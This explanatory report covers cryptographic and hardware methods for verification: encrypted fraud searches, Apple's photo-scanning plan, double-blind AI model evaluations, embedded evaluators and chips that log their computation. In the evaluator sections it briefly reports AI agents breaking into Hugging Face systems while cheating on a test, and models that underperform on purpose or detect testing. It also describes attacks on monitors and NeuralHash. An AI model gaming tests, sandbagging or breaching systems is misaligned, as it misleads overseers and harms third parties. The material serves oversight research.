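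These results are limited because a real system should use three separate cloud providers, and the full-sized test across three distant regions failed for technical reasons. The program also saved time by letting the servers see how many business partners each company had, on the assumption that nobody could identify a company from that number. The prototype relied on all three servers following the protocol, with extra checks to compensate.

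The Estonian government appears not to have used the system to find tax fraud, although Garfinkel said in his 2018 talk that he believed it had. Bogdanov and colleagues write that the president accepted a revised law and the tax board went on to develop an unencrypted system for late 2014. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* describes tests of the encrypted version but no deployment.

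Another reason besides speed was that the board's analysts disliked having to tell the other server operators what their programs looked for, since until then they had kept their methods to themselves. If the traders' association knows the test for fraud, its members may learn how to evade it. But the same requirement protects companies from misuse, because the board can't run a new search unless the other operators agree.

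Estonia did use the technology on real government records for a less contentious purpose. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes a study in which statisticians linked ten million tax records to the country's university records to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The servers accepted only queries from the agreed study plan.

### Purchases of weapons ingredients

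European law already requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors (chemicals used to make explosives) within 24 hours, according to the European Parliament. But each seller can judge only the purchases it sees, so it may not suspect someone who buys each ingredient for a bomb from a different shop.

Set intersection could find customers who had bought every ingredient on a list, even if no shop had sold them more than one. Secure multiparty computation could also add up quantities. If the limit for some chemical is 10 kilograms a month and a customer buys 4 kilograms from each of three shops, no shop would see a violation, but the joint computation would find the total of 12 kilograms and release only that customer's name.

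Nobody seems to have built such a system for weapons ingredients. The closest work is in banking, where criminals spread payments over several banks to hide them. Van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers describe how the Dutch institute TNO and two banks, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, studied whether secure multiparty computation could detect this. Chemicals would be harder to track than payments. Every bank account has a number and a verified owner, but a chemical buyer with cash or a borrowed identity card can look like several people, and the search would cover only shops that take part.

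### Ten plots among 100 million people

Encryption protects the people whom a search does not flag, so the loss of privacy depends on how many it flags by mistake. Suppose that a country of 100 million people contains ten plots, each the work of one person. A search detects 90% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. That sounds accurate, but it produces these results:

| | People | Share flagged | Alarms |
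|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,990 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. If the country repeated the search every month and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 120,000 innocent people a year. For half the alarms to be genuine, the search could flag only about one innocent person in 11 million.

Investigators can get closer to this by combining clues. If they ran a second, equally accurate test on everyone the search flagged, they would be left with eight plotters and one innocent person, on average. This works only if the two tests err for unrelated reasons. A chemistry teacher whose purchases trigger one alarm may well trigger a second by reading about explosives.

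The search for the bank robber was precise because there were several robberies. Suppose that a region has five million phones and that 50,000 of them, or 1%, were near each bank at the time it was robbed. If people moved about at random, about 500 phones would have been near both of the first two banks, and about five near the first three. A fourth robbery would probably rule out all the innocent people's phones. A lone plotter who has not yet done anything leaves far fewer clues.

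Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on the danger and on what happens after an alarm. A government might reasonably accept 10,000 discreet checks of purchase records to stop nine attacks that could each kill a million people. Raids on 10,000 homes would be much harder to justify, and they would take time from the officers who should be trying to stop the nine attacks.

### Statistics about many, or a search for one

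Differential privacy, the method of adding noise to answers, may seem a natural way to limit this harm. Craddock, Archer and colleagues (2023), in *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques*, include it among their tools for official statistics. Its definition shows why it can't help to find a single offender. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ in one entry. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

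Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

If ε is 0.1, for example, changing one entry can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many of the country's 10,000 laboratories own large fermentation tanks. Changing one laboratory's record changes the answer by at most one, so random noise of about 1/ε, or 10, is enough to meet the definition. If the true number is 2,340, the published figure will typically be off by about 0.4%, which hardly matters.

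Suppose that one laboratory is secretly making a weapon, and an inspector wants a program that names the guilty laboratory, whichever it is, with a probability of 90%. Let *D* be the actual records, and *D*′ the same records with that laboratory's entry changed to a harmless one. By the inequality, the program must also name that laboratory with a probability of at least 0.9 ÷ 1.105, or 81%, when the laboratory is innocent. The same holds for every other laboratory, so the program would wrongly name most of the country's laboratories.

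A program that detected 90% of offenders and wrongly accused one innocent laboratory in 10,000 would need an *e*^ε of at least 9,000. At that level, differential privacy protects almost nobody. The value is so high because the technique is designed to hide whatever is particular to one record, which a search for a secret laboratory has to reveal. *Privacy and Confidentiality in an e-Commerce World* raised a similar objection to proposals for finding terrorists by data mining, which promised the protection of a statistical database but were meant to reveal individual records.

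### Apple's plan to check photographs

Segal and colleagues limited their proposal to records held by businesses and explicitly excluded data on people's own devices. In August 2021, Apple announced a search that would begin on the phone itself, to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that its American customers uploaded to its iCloud storage service.

The phone would first use a program called NeuralHash to turn each photograph into a short fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, NeuralHash was designed to give the same result after someone resized or compressed an image. The phone would also hold a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which Apple had scrambled with a secret key so that the phone's owner could not read it.

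Before each upload, the phone would make an encrypted package containing the fingerprint and a small copy of the photograph. Private set intersection would let Apple open the outer layer only if the photograph matched the list, and the phone would not receive the result. Each match would give Apple one share of a key to the inner layer, split by Shamir's method, which also protects SecureDNA's key. Apple could reconstruct the key only when it had 30 shares. Its employees could then examine the copies of the matching images and report the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

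Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million photographs, and Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing at least one false match. If a single match were enough to flag an account, about a million of every 100 million innocent customers with libraries that size would be flagged. A library of five million photographs would contain about five false matches on average, but its chance of reaching a threshold of 30 would be about three in 100 trillion.

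The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody causes them on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others had made harmless images whose fingerprints matched chosen targets. An attacker could have sent someone 30 of these images. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, that its servers would check every match with a second, secret fingerprint, and that employees would look at the images before reporting anyone. These safeguards would probably have caught most malicious matches, but the claimed error rate depended on them as well as on the cryptography.

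Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers (2021) raised broader objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Offenders could alter images to avoid a match or use another service. The scanning program would give hackers a new target on every phone. Their main objection was that the technique would work just as well for any other material. Once the program was on phones, a government could demand that it look for political images or scan files people never upload.

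Apple answered that other companies already searched customers' photographs on their own servers, where they could see everything, while its design would reveal nothing about most customers. It promised to refuse any government request to add other material. Every phone would carry the same list of images, so nobody could put a different one on a dissident's phone. The list would include only images that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the copy on their phones.

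Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a letter the following year, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which had been the critics' main concern.

### Who controls the list

Perfect cryptography would not have met this concern, because whoever controls the list decides what phones search for. Cryptography could prove that a phone compared its owner's photographs with the published list and revealed only the matches, but the proof would still be valid if the list also contained posters from a protest movement.

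The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) that "cryptography rearranges power." He argues that the design of a cryptographic system decides who can do what, and is therefore political even when it looks like pure mathematics. Apple's plan would have let whoever compiled the list search every participating phone at once. Apple would have given up little, because it would still have held the keys to the photographs stored on iCloud.

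Publishing the list would let everyone check it, but this is impossible for many of the most important searches. Nobody can lawfully publish images of child abuse for inspection, and SecureDNA has reasons to hide its list of hazards. A commitment shows that the list is the same for everyone and that nobody has secretly changed it, but it doesn't show what is on the list.

Apple's requirement that two countries supply each image is a form of flow governance, and it would have stopped a single government from secretly adding a poster. Two allied governments could still have added one together, but Apple's employees would have seen it when they reviewed the matches. These protections would have failed if a law had compelled Apple to accept the new entries and report the matches.

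Governments do put this kind of pressure on companies. After abandoning the scanning plan, Apple offered customers stronger iCloud encryption that Apple itself could not undo. Monteiro describes how Britain issued an order against this feature. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and challenged the order. After American officials intervened, newspapers reported that Britain had dropped the order, and later that it had issued another. Apple's resistance suggests that its promise was sincere, but its British customers lost the protection anyway.

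The Estonian design handles control better than Apple's, because a body that represents the people whose records are searched operates one of the servers and must approve each search. For a list of weapons ingredients or abuse images, several independent auditors could inspect the entries, and any change could require their keys. This would make abuse harder, but it would also reveal the secret list to more people. Customers would also have to trust that the auditors were independent, which is difficult in a country whose government appoints all of them.

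### Whether a perfect search would invade anyone's privacy

Garfinkel is relatively hopeful about searches of this kind. He defines privacy as what people lose when others learn facts about them that they would rather keep to themselves. By this standard, he argues, technology has often increased privacy. Separate bedrooms, cars and the internet let people keep secrets from their families and neighbours, but people have lost privacy to governments and companies, which now know far more about them. He blames this loss partly on the bundling problem, and thinks better techniques could eventually ease that problem and reverse some of the loss.

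Garfinkel also expects automation to have some benefits. In his 2018 talk, he mentioned that employees of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, had looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a nickname for the practice, LoveInt. A program has no personal motive to do this, and auditors can examine one program more easily than thousands of analysts.

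If privacy is only a matter of what others learn, a search that never made mistakes would do innocent people no harm. Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks this kind of conclusion leaves something out. He criticizes the main argument against giving police access to encrypted data, which is that any way in for the police will also let in criminals and foreign spies. That argument has been effective, but it treats privacy as a kind of security. It would have little force against a protocol that let in only the police, which many cryptographers are trying to design.

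In *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require services to keep the ability to decrypt messages, because this would endanger all users. Monteiro notes that one commentator thinks the ruling could still allow a technique that does not weaken everyone's security.

Monteiro finds signs of a broader idea of privacy in the objections to Apple's plan, some of which would apply even if the system were secure. He deliberately doesn't say what that idea is. His argument therefore shows that many critics care about more than security, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

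One plausible reason is that a search affects people before it reveals anything. A person who knows that a program checks every photograph against a secret list may avoid keeping a picture of a demonstration, even if the list contains no such pictures. This harm comes from someone else's power to decide what counts as a match, and a lower error rate does not reduce it. The objection is weaker against a search for a few chemicals under a public law than against a search of everyone's photographs and messages, because people know which chemicals the program looks for and few have any reason to buy them.

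European governments have been arguing over the broader kind of search since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material online. The proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have let authorities order messaging services to look for such material. On services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, that would in practice have meant scanning on users' devices. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, but the law still needed the approval of the European Parliament, which had wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages altogether. Monteiro's account, published in March 2026, describes a proposal that no longer required scanning on devices, although some critics feared that other provisions could bring the requirement back once officials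 began applying the law.

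## Testing a secret AI model with secret questions

A government that wants to know whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon has to ask the model about such weapons. The most revealing questions come from specialists who know where most attempts fail, and a list of those questions would help an attacker. The company that owns the model also needs to keep its weights secret. These are the billions of numbers that the company sets during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

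Until recently, one side always had to risk exposing its secrets, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft. Either the company sent its model to the testers, or the testers sent their questions to the company. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare sending the questions to setting an exam the student has already seen. If the questions get into the training data, a later model may simply have memorised the answers. Contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected testers' questions, but a government would have to trust a company a great deal to send it classified material on that basis.

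### How two sides can share a sealed machine

Both sides can put their secrets into a secure enclave. Before they do, attestation has to show each of them that the machine really is an enclave and runs the agreed software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that works roughly like this:

1. The company and the tester agree on the software that the enclave will run, and each computes its fingerprint independently.
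2. The enclave starts up, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of everything it has loaded. This is the measurement.
3. The software creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that opens it.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. It uses a signing key that the manufacturer built in and that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
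5. Each side checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own fingerprint from step 1. If anyone has changed a single character of the software, the two will differ.
6. If everything matches, the company sends its model in encrypted form and the tester does the same with its questions. Each locks its decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends that too.
7. The enclave decrypts both files, puts the questions to the model and works out the score.
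8. Only the score leaves, with a second signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program.

The statement in step 4 has to include the public key. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show both sides the measurement of a genuine enclave, give them its own public key, and decrypt everything they sent.

A single score reveals almost nothing about the weights. A test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so a score carries less than nine bits of information, while even a small model with eight billion weights of four bits each takes up 32 billion bits. The questions are less safe if the company is allowed to repeat the test. It could submit a model altered to answer correctly only when a question mentions plutonium, and the score would show roughly how many questions do. The tester therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

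### Trials in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined first tried this across two organisations in 2024, with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions. The enclave was a Microsoft cloud server with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection.

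Each side also prepared a mock version of its file, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the mock files, and staff from both organisations read and approved it. They could also see a log of every action. Neither side needed to see the other's real file, and only the researcher who started the test received the results. However, the researcher could see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would want to hide in a real test.

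Trask and colleagues report that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest writing, checking and approving the program. Participants asked for a simpler sign that all was well, like the padlock in web browsers. The trial was a useful rehearsal of the procedure, but it put only five questions to an old model, so it shows little about a large test. Trask and colleagues warn that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages might leak information about the model.

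A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Isaac and colleagues think the method will be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, but no government is known to have used it for classified questions about weapons. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and expects them to inform voluntary standards.

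The enclaves in the 2026 trial ran on Google's cloud service, so the testers sent their secrets to machines belonging to the company whose model they were testing. Attestation is meant to make this safe.

### What the seal costs, and where it fails

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge made the best measurements of cost. They tested a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model with eight billion weights, in an Amazon enclave with no graphics chip. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic language.

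| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or word fragments, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference came from doing without a graphics chip. Generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take four minutes on the graphics chip and seven and a half hours in the enclave, where it would still cost only $2.90.

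Newer hardware should remove most of this penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a finished system on suitable graphics chips might cost as little as five times the ordinary price, and Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss below 5% for the graphics enclave itself. The largest models are harder to test because they need many chips at once, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several graphics chips.

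The Cambridge researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered fewer questions correctly. This matters for safety because a compressed model might fail a question about weapons that the full model could answer. The enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the full one, but that doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

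A company could also submit a harmless model for testing and sell a different one. Bluemke and colleagues suggested a public registry of audited models to prevent this, and Schnabl and colleagues later built the idea into their protocol. In their protocol, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which checks the model's fingerprint against the published audit and signs each reply. This protects customers, but nobody outside the company would receive a signature for a model used only internally.

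All of this depends on trusting the hardware's manufacturer. Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers would let people choose which result to believe, but it would also expose the secrets if any one enclave failed. If each of three enclaves had an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 14%.

In 2025, researchers used physical access to break several commercial enclaves, and the manufacturers replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such attacks. This is a problem for inspections, because the party with physical access to the machine may have a reason to cheat. Testers could ask for a machine in a neutral building, or for guards and tamper-evident seals like those proposed for warheads. Either measure would add physical security to a method that appears purely digital. Plans for attestation across whole data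 centres are also vulnerable to physical attacks.

### Proving an answer without trusting a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector does not have to rely on the chip's manufacturer. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights. When the inspector sends a question, the company returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way would take about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the inspector can choose a random column of numbers, *r*, multiply B by *r*, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times *r*. This takes about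 50 million multiplications, and a false C would almost certainly fail. Proofs for AI models use related random checks, with commitments that keep the weights hidden.

Preparing the proof is still very slow. In 2024, developers reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, whose smallest version is about 100 times smaller than that model. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. The largest commercial models are far bigger than either of these, and no company seems to have published a proof for one.

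At 15 minutes a proof, a test with 500 questions would take just over five days on one machine. The inspector could cut this to seven and a half hours by having the company commit to all 500 answers and then asking it to prove 30 chosen at random. If the company had falsified 50 of the answers, the inspector would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one.

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof protects the model's weights but exposes the questions, because the company has to see a question to run its model on it and prove the answer. Faster proofs would not change this. Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the questions too, but it would require much more computation. For classified questions, enclaves are currently the more practical option.

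### A nuclear classifier built from a shared list

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, found a simpler way to cooperate in 2025. They wanted to detect people who asked Anthropic's model, Claude, for help with nuclear weapons. The NNSA knew which requests were dangerous but could not reveal everything it knew, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations.

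The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds, and tested it on several hundred invented prompts instead of real conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

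The second figure is only limited evidence that false alarms would be rare. If the test included 150 harmless prompts, for example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of them would still have about a 5% chance of passing without an error. At that rate, it would flag 20,000 of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. When Anthropic began using the classifier on some real conversations, it wrongly flagged people discussing events in the Middle East. Anthropic could identify these conversations as harmless by looking at flagged conversations together.

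This arrangement required no new cryptography, and the agency did not have to receive any user data. But Anthropic could still read the conversations, and users could not check what was on the list. As with Apple's plan for photographs, they had to trust the people who wrote the list and the company that applied it. Enclaves could address part of this problem. Anthropic has described a set of tools called confidential inference that would make users' data readable only inside servers that could prove they were trustworthy.

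### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A sealed test runs questions chosen in advance on a model that the company chose to submit. The score doesn't show how training produced a dangerous behaviour, what the model does during months of work inside the company, or whether managers ignored an earlier warning. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Secret questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it may still detect that it is being tested.

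A score can leave out how a model behaved during a test. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposes to investigate such incidents. METR's investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

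In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

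On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of its models' architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it considers the removal justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

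OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The projects are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic.

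| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful actions | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
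| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions under which its staff will work. Challenge inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar duty to report how much access they received.

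In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027.

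Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator can't erase a trade secret from memory after a test as an enclave can. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working at a rival laboratory at the same time. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people. Anthropic told Reuters that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

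The evaluators' independence is also a concern, and is an instance of the recursive oversight problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has called for a ban on evaluators doing other significant business with the companies they examine.

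Even evaluators with generous access may not have time to use it. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending six days on site in total. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

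Still, outsiders with access can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. In October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Embedded evaluators could also make sealed tests more useful. With access to a company's servers, they could check whether the fingerprint in an enclave's signed statement belongs to the model that employees use every day. A government could then put classified questions to that model inside the enclave without showing the questions to the company or the evaluators. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

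## AI chips that report what they have computed

A sealed test shows what one AI model can do, but not whether the company is training a more dangerous model that it has not submitted. To find out, inspectors would need to know what the company's computers have been running. They could not learn this about every laptop in a country, but the most powerful models need thousands of specialised chips working together for months, at a cost that can reach billions of dollars.

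If 10,000 chips can train a model in 100 days, ten chips would take about 274 years. A developer who wants to train a model quickly therefore needs many chips, which only a few companies can design or make. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider these chips the best thing for inspectors to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and code and data are easy to hide because they take up so little space.

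Baker and colleagues aim to check only "large-scale" computing, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips over several months. This exempts most businesses and researchers, but it also misses dangerous activity that needs only a few chips, such as running a stolen model for a small group of terrorists.

A treaty might require states to test powerful models before releasing them widely, or forbid training runs above a certain size. In either case, inspectors would have to identify the models, data and code that the chips had used, so that they could test whether these met the rules.

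### Three things to check

The host first declares its large groups of chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place as described and complied with the treaty. Next, they check that this work accounts for everything the known data centres did. Finally, they look for data centres or large collections of chips that the host has not declared.

A host that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the host will hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it is 20%. The host could also combine a little unexplained work at a known site with a small hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the treaty's limit, so that two violations too small to detect can't add up to a forbidden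 one.

Warhead inspectors face similar tasks, but a warhead's purpose is fixed, while the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors therefore need a record of how the host used the chips over time, as well as a count of them.

### A second processor inside the seal

One way to get this record is to attach a device to every chip. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher based in Britain and known as davidad, came up with one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that nobody could flout them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a three-part study, which begins with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees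 for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

In this design, a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can therefore record what the chip receives and sends, encrypt anything that leaves, and sign statements about the chip's work with a private key kept inside the enclosure.

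Neither side then has to trust the AI chip, which is very complicated and contains many of its manufacturer's secrets. The guarantee processor can be much simpler and its design can be public, so both sides can examine it. It also doesn't have to repeat all the AI chip's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the study, suggests that the processor should be able to check one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip at a time, which would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

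The enclosure has to stop the host from tampering with either processor. Its walls could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it, and other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors working if the host unplugged the machine. If the sensors detected an attack, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key, which a thief could use to sign false records. The device could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a voltage surge.

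If a treaty only needs to detect violations, a seal that shows signs of tampering may be enough, because inspectors could open a random sample of machines and look for damage. A seal that disables the chip becomes necessary when the host might openly break a promise not to do something.

Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so air or liquid has to flow through the walls without leaving a path for a probe. Manufacturers already sell sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, and Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under an American security standard. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

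The cost of opening an enclosure undetected matters because a large violation requires breaking many of them. If opening one cost $1 million and a forbidden training run needed 5,000 chips, the host would have to spend $5 billion. A stolen key that worked for all the chips would remove this protection, so each device needs its own key.

### Adding up the operations

A treaty might limit the number of operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) used to train a model. Each guarantee processor can count the operations on its own chip, but the inspector needs the total for a model that thousands of chips trained together.

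Keeping one running total can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the new result back. The correct total is 3,000. But if A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

1. The host switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor then starts a log with a new identity for its chip and a count of zero.
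2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor adds up the counts and compares the total with the limit. If the total is lower, it signs a certificate that the model was "trained with less than X operations".

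In the example, B's log contains 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. When the data return to A, its processor adds B's 1,000 and leaves its own count at 2,000, so the total is correct. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes these chips usually exchange. The certificate can leave out the exact number of operations, the model's architecture and its training data.

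The host could still try to evade the limit by stopping a training run just below it, copying the partly trained model out of the cluster, and bringing it back as "data" for a new run whose count started at zero. To prevent this, auditors could inspect incoming data and sign its fingerprint. The devices could also refuse any large file whose fingerprint was less than three months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a host would then need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷.

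### Equipment for existing data centres

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build these devices into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Because this would be slow, researchers have looked for equipment that could be added to existing data centres.

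A network tap copies some of the data that travel between machines. Chips training one model together constantly exchange results, and inspectors could compare a random sample of this traffic with what the declared work should produce. A tap between racks of servers is fairly easy to add, but it misses traffic within a rack. Capturing every exchange between individual chips would require changes to hardware that manufacturers keep secret and often package with the chips. Taps also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

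The host would worry that a tap could be used to steal its models. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design and keep the taps off the internet, with physical limits on how much data they can send out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card, which connects each server to the others. Amazon already uses its own network cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another, so parts of this approach have been in commercial use for years.

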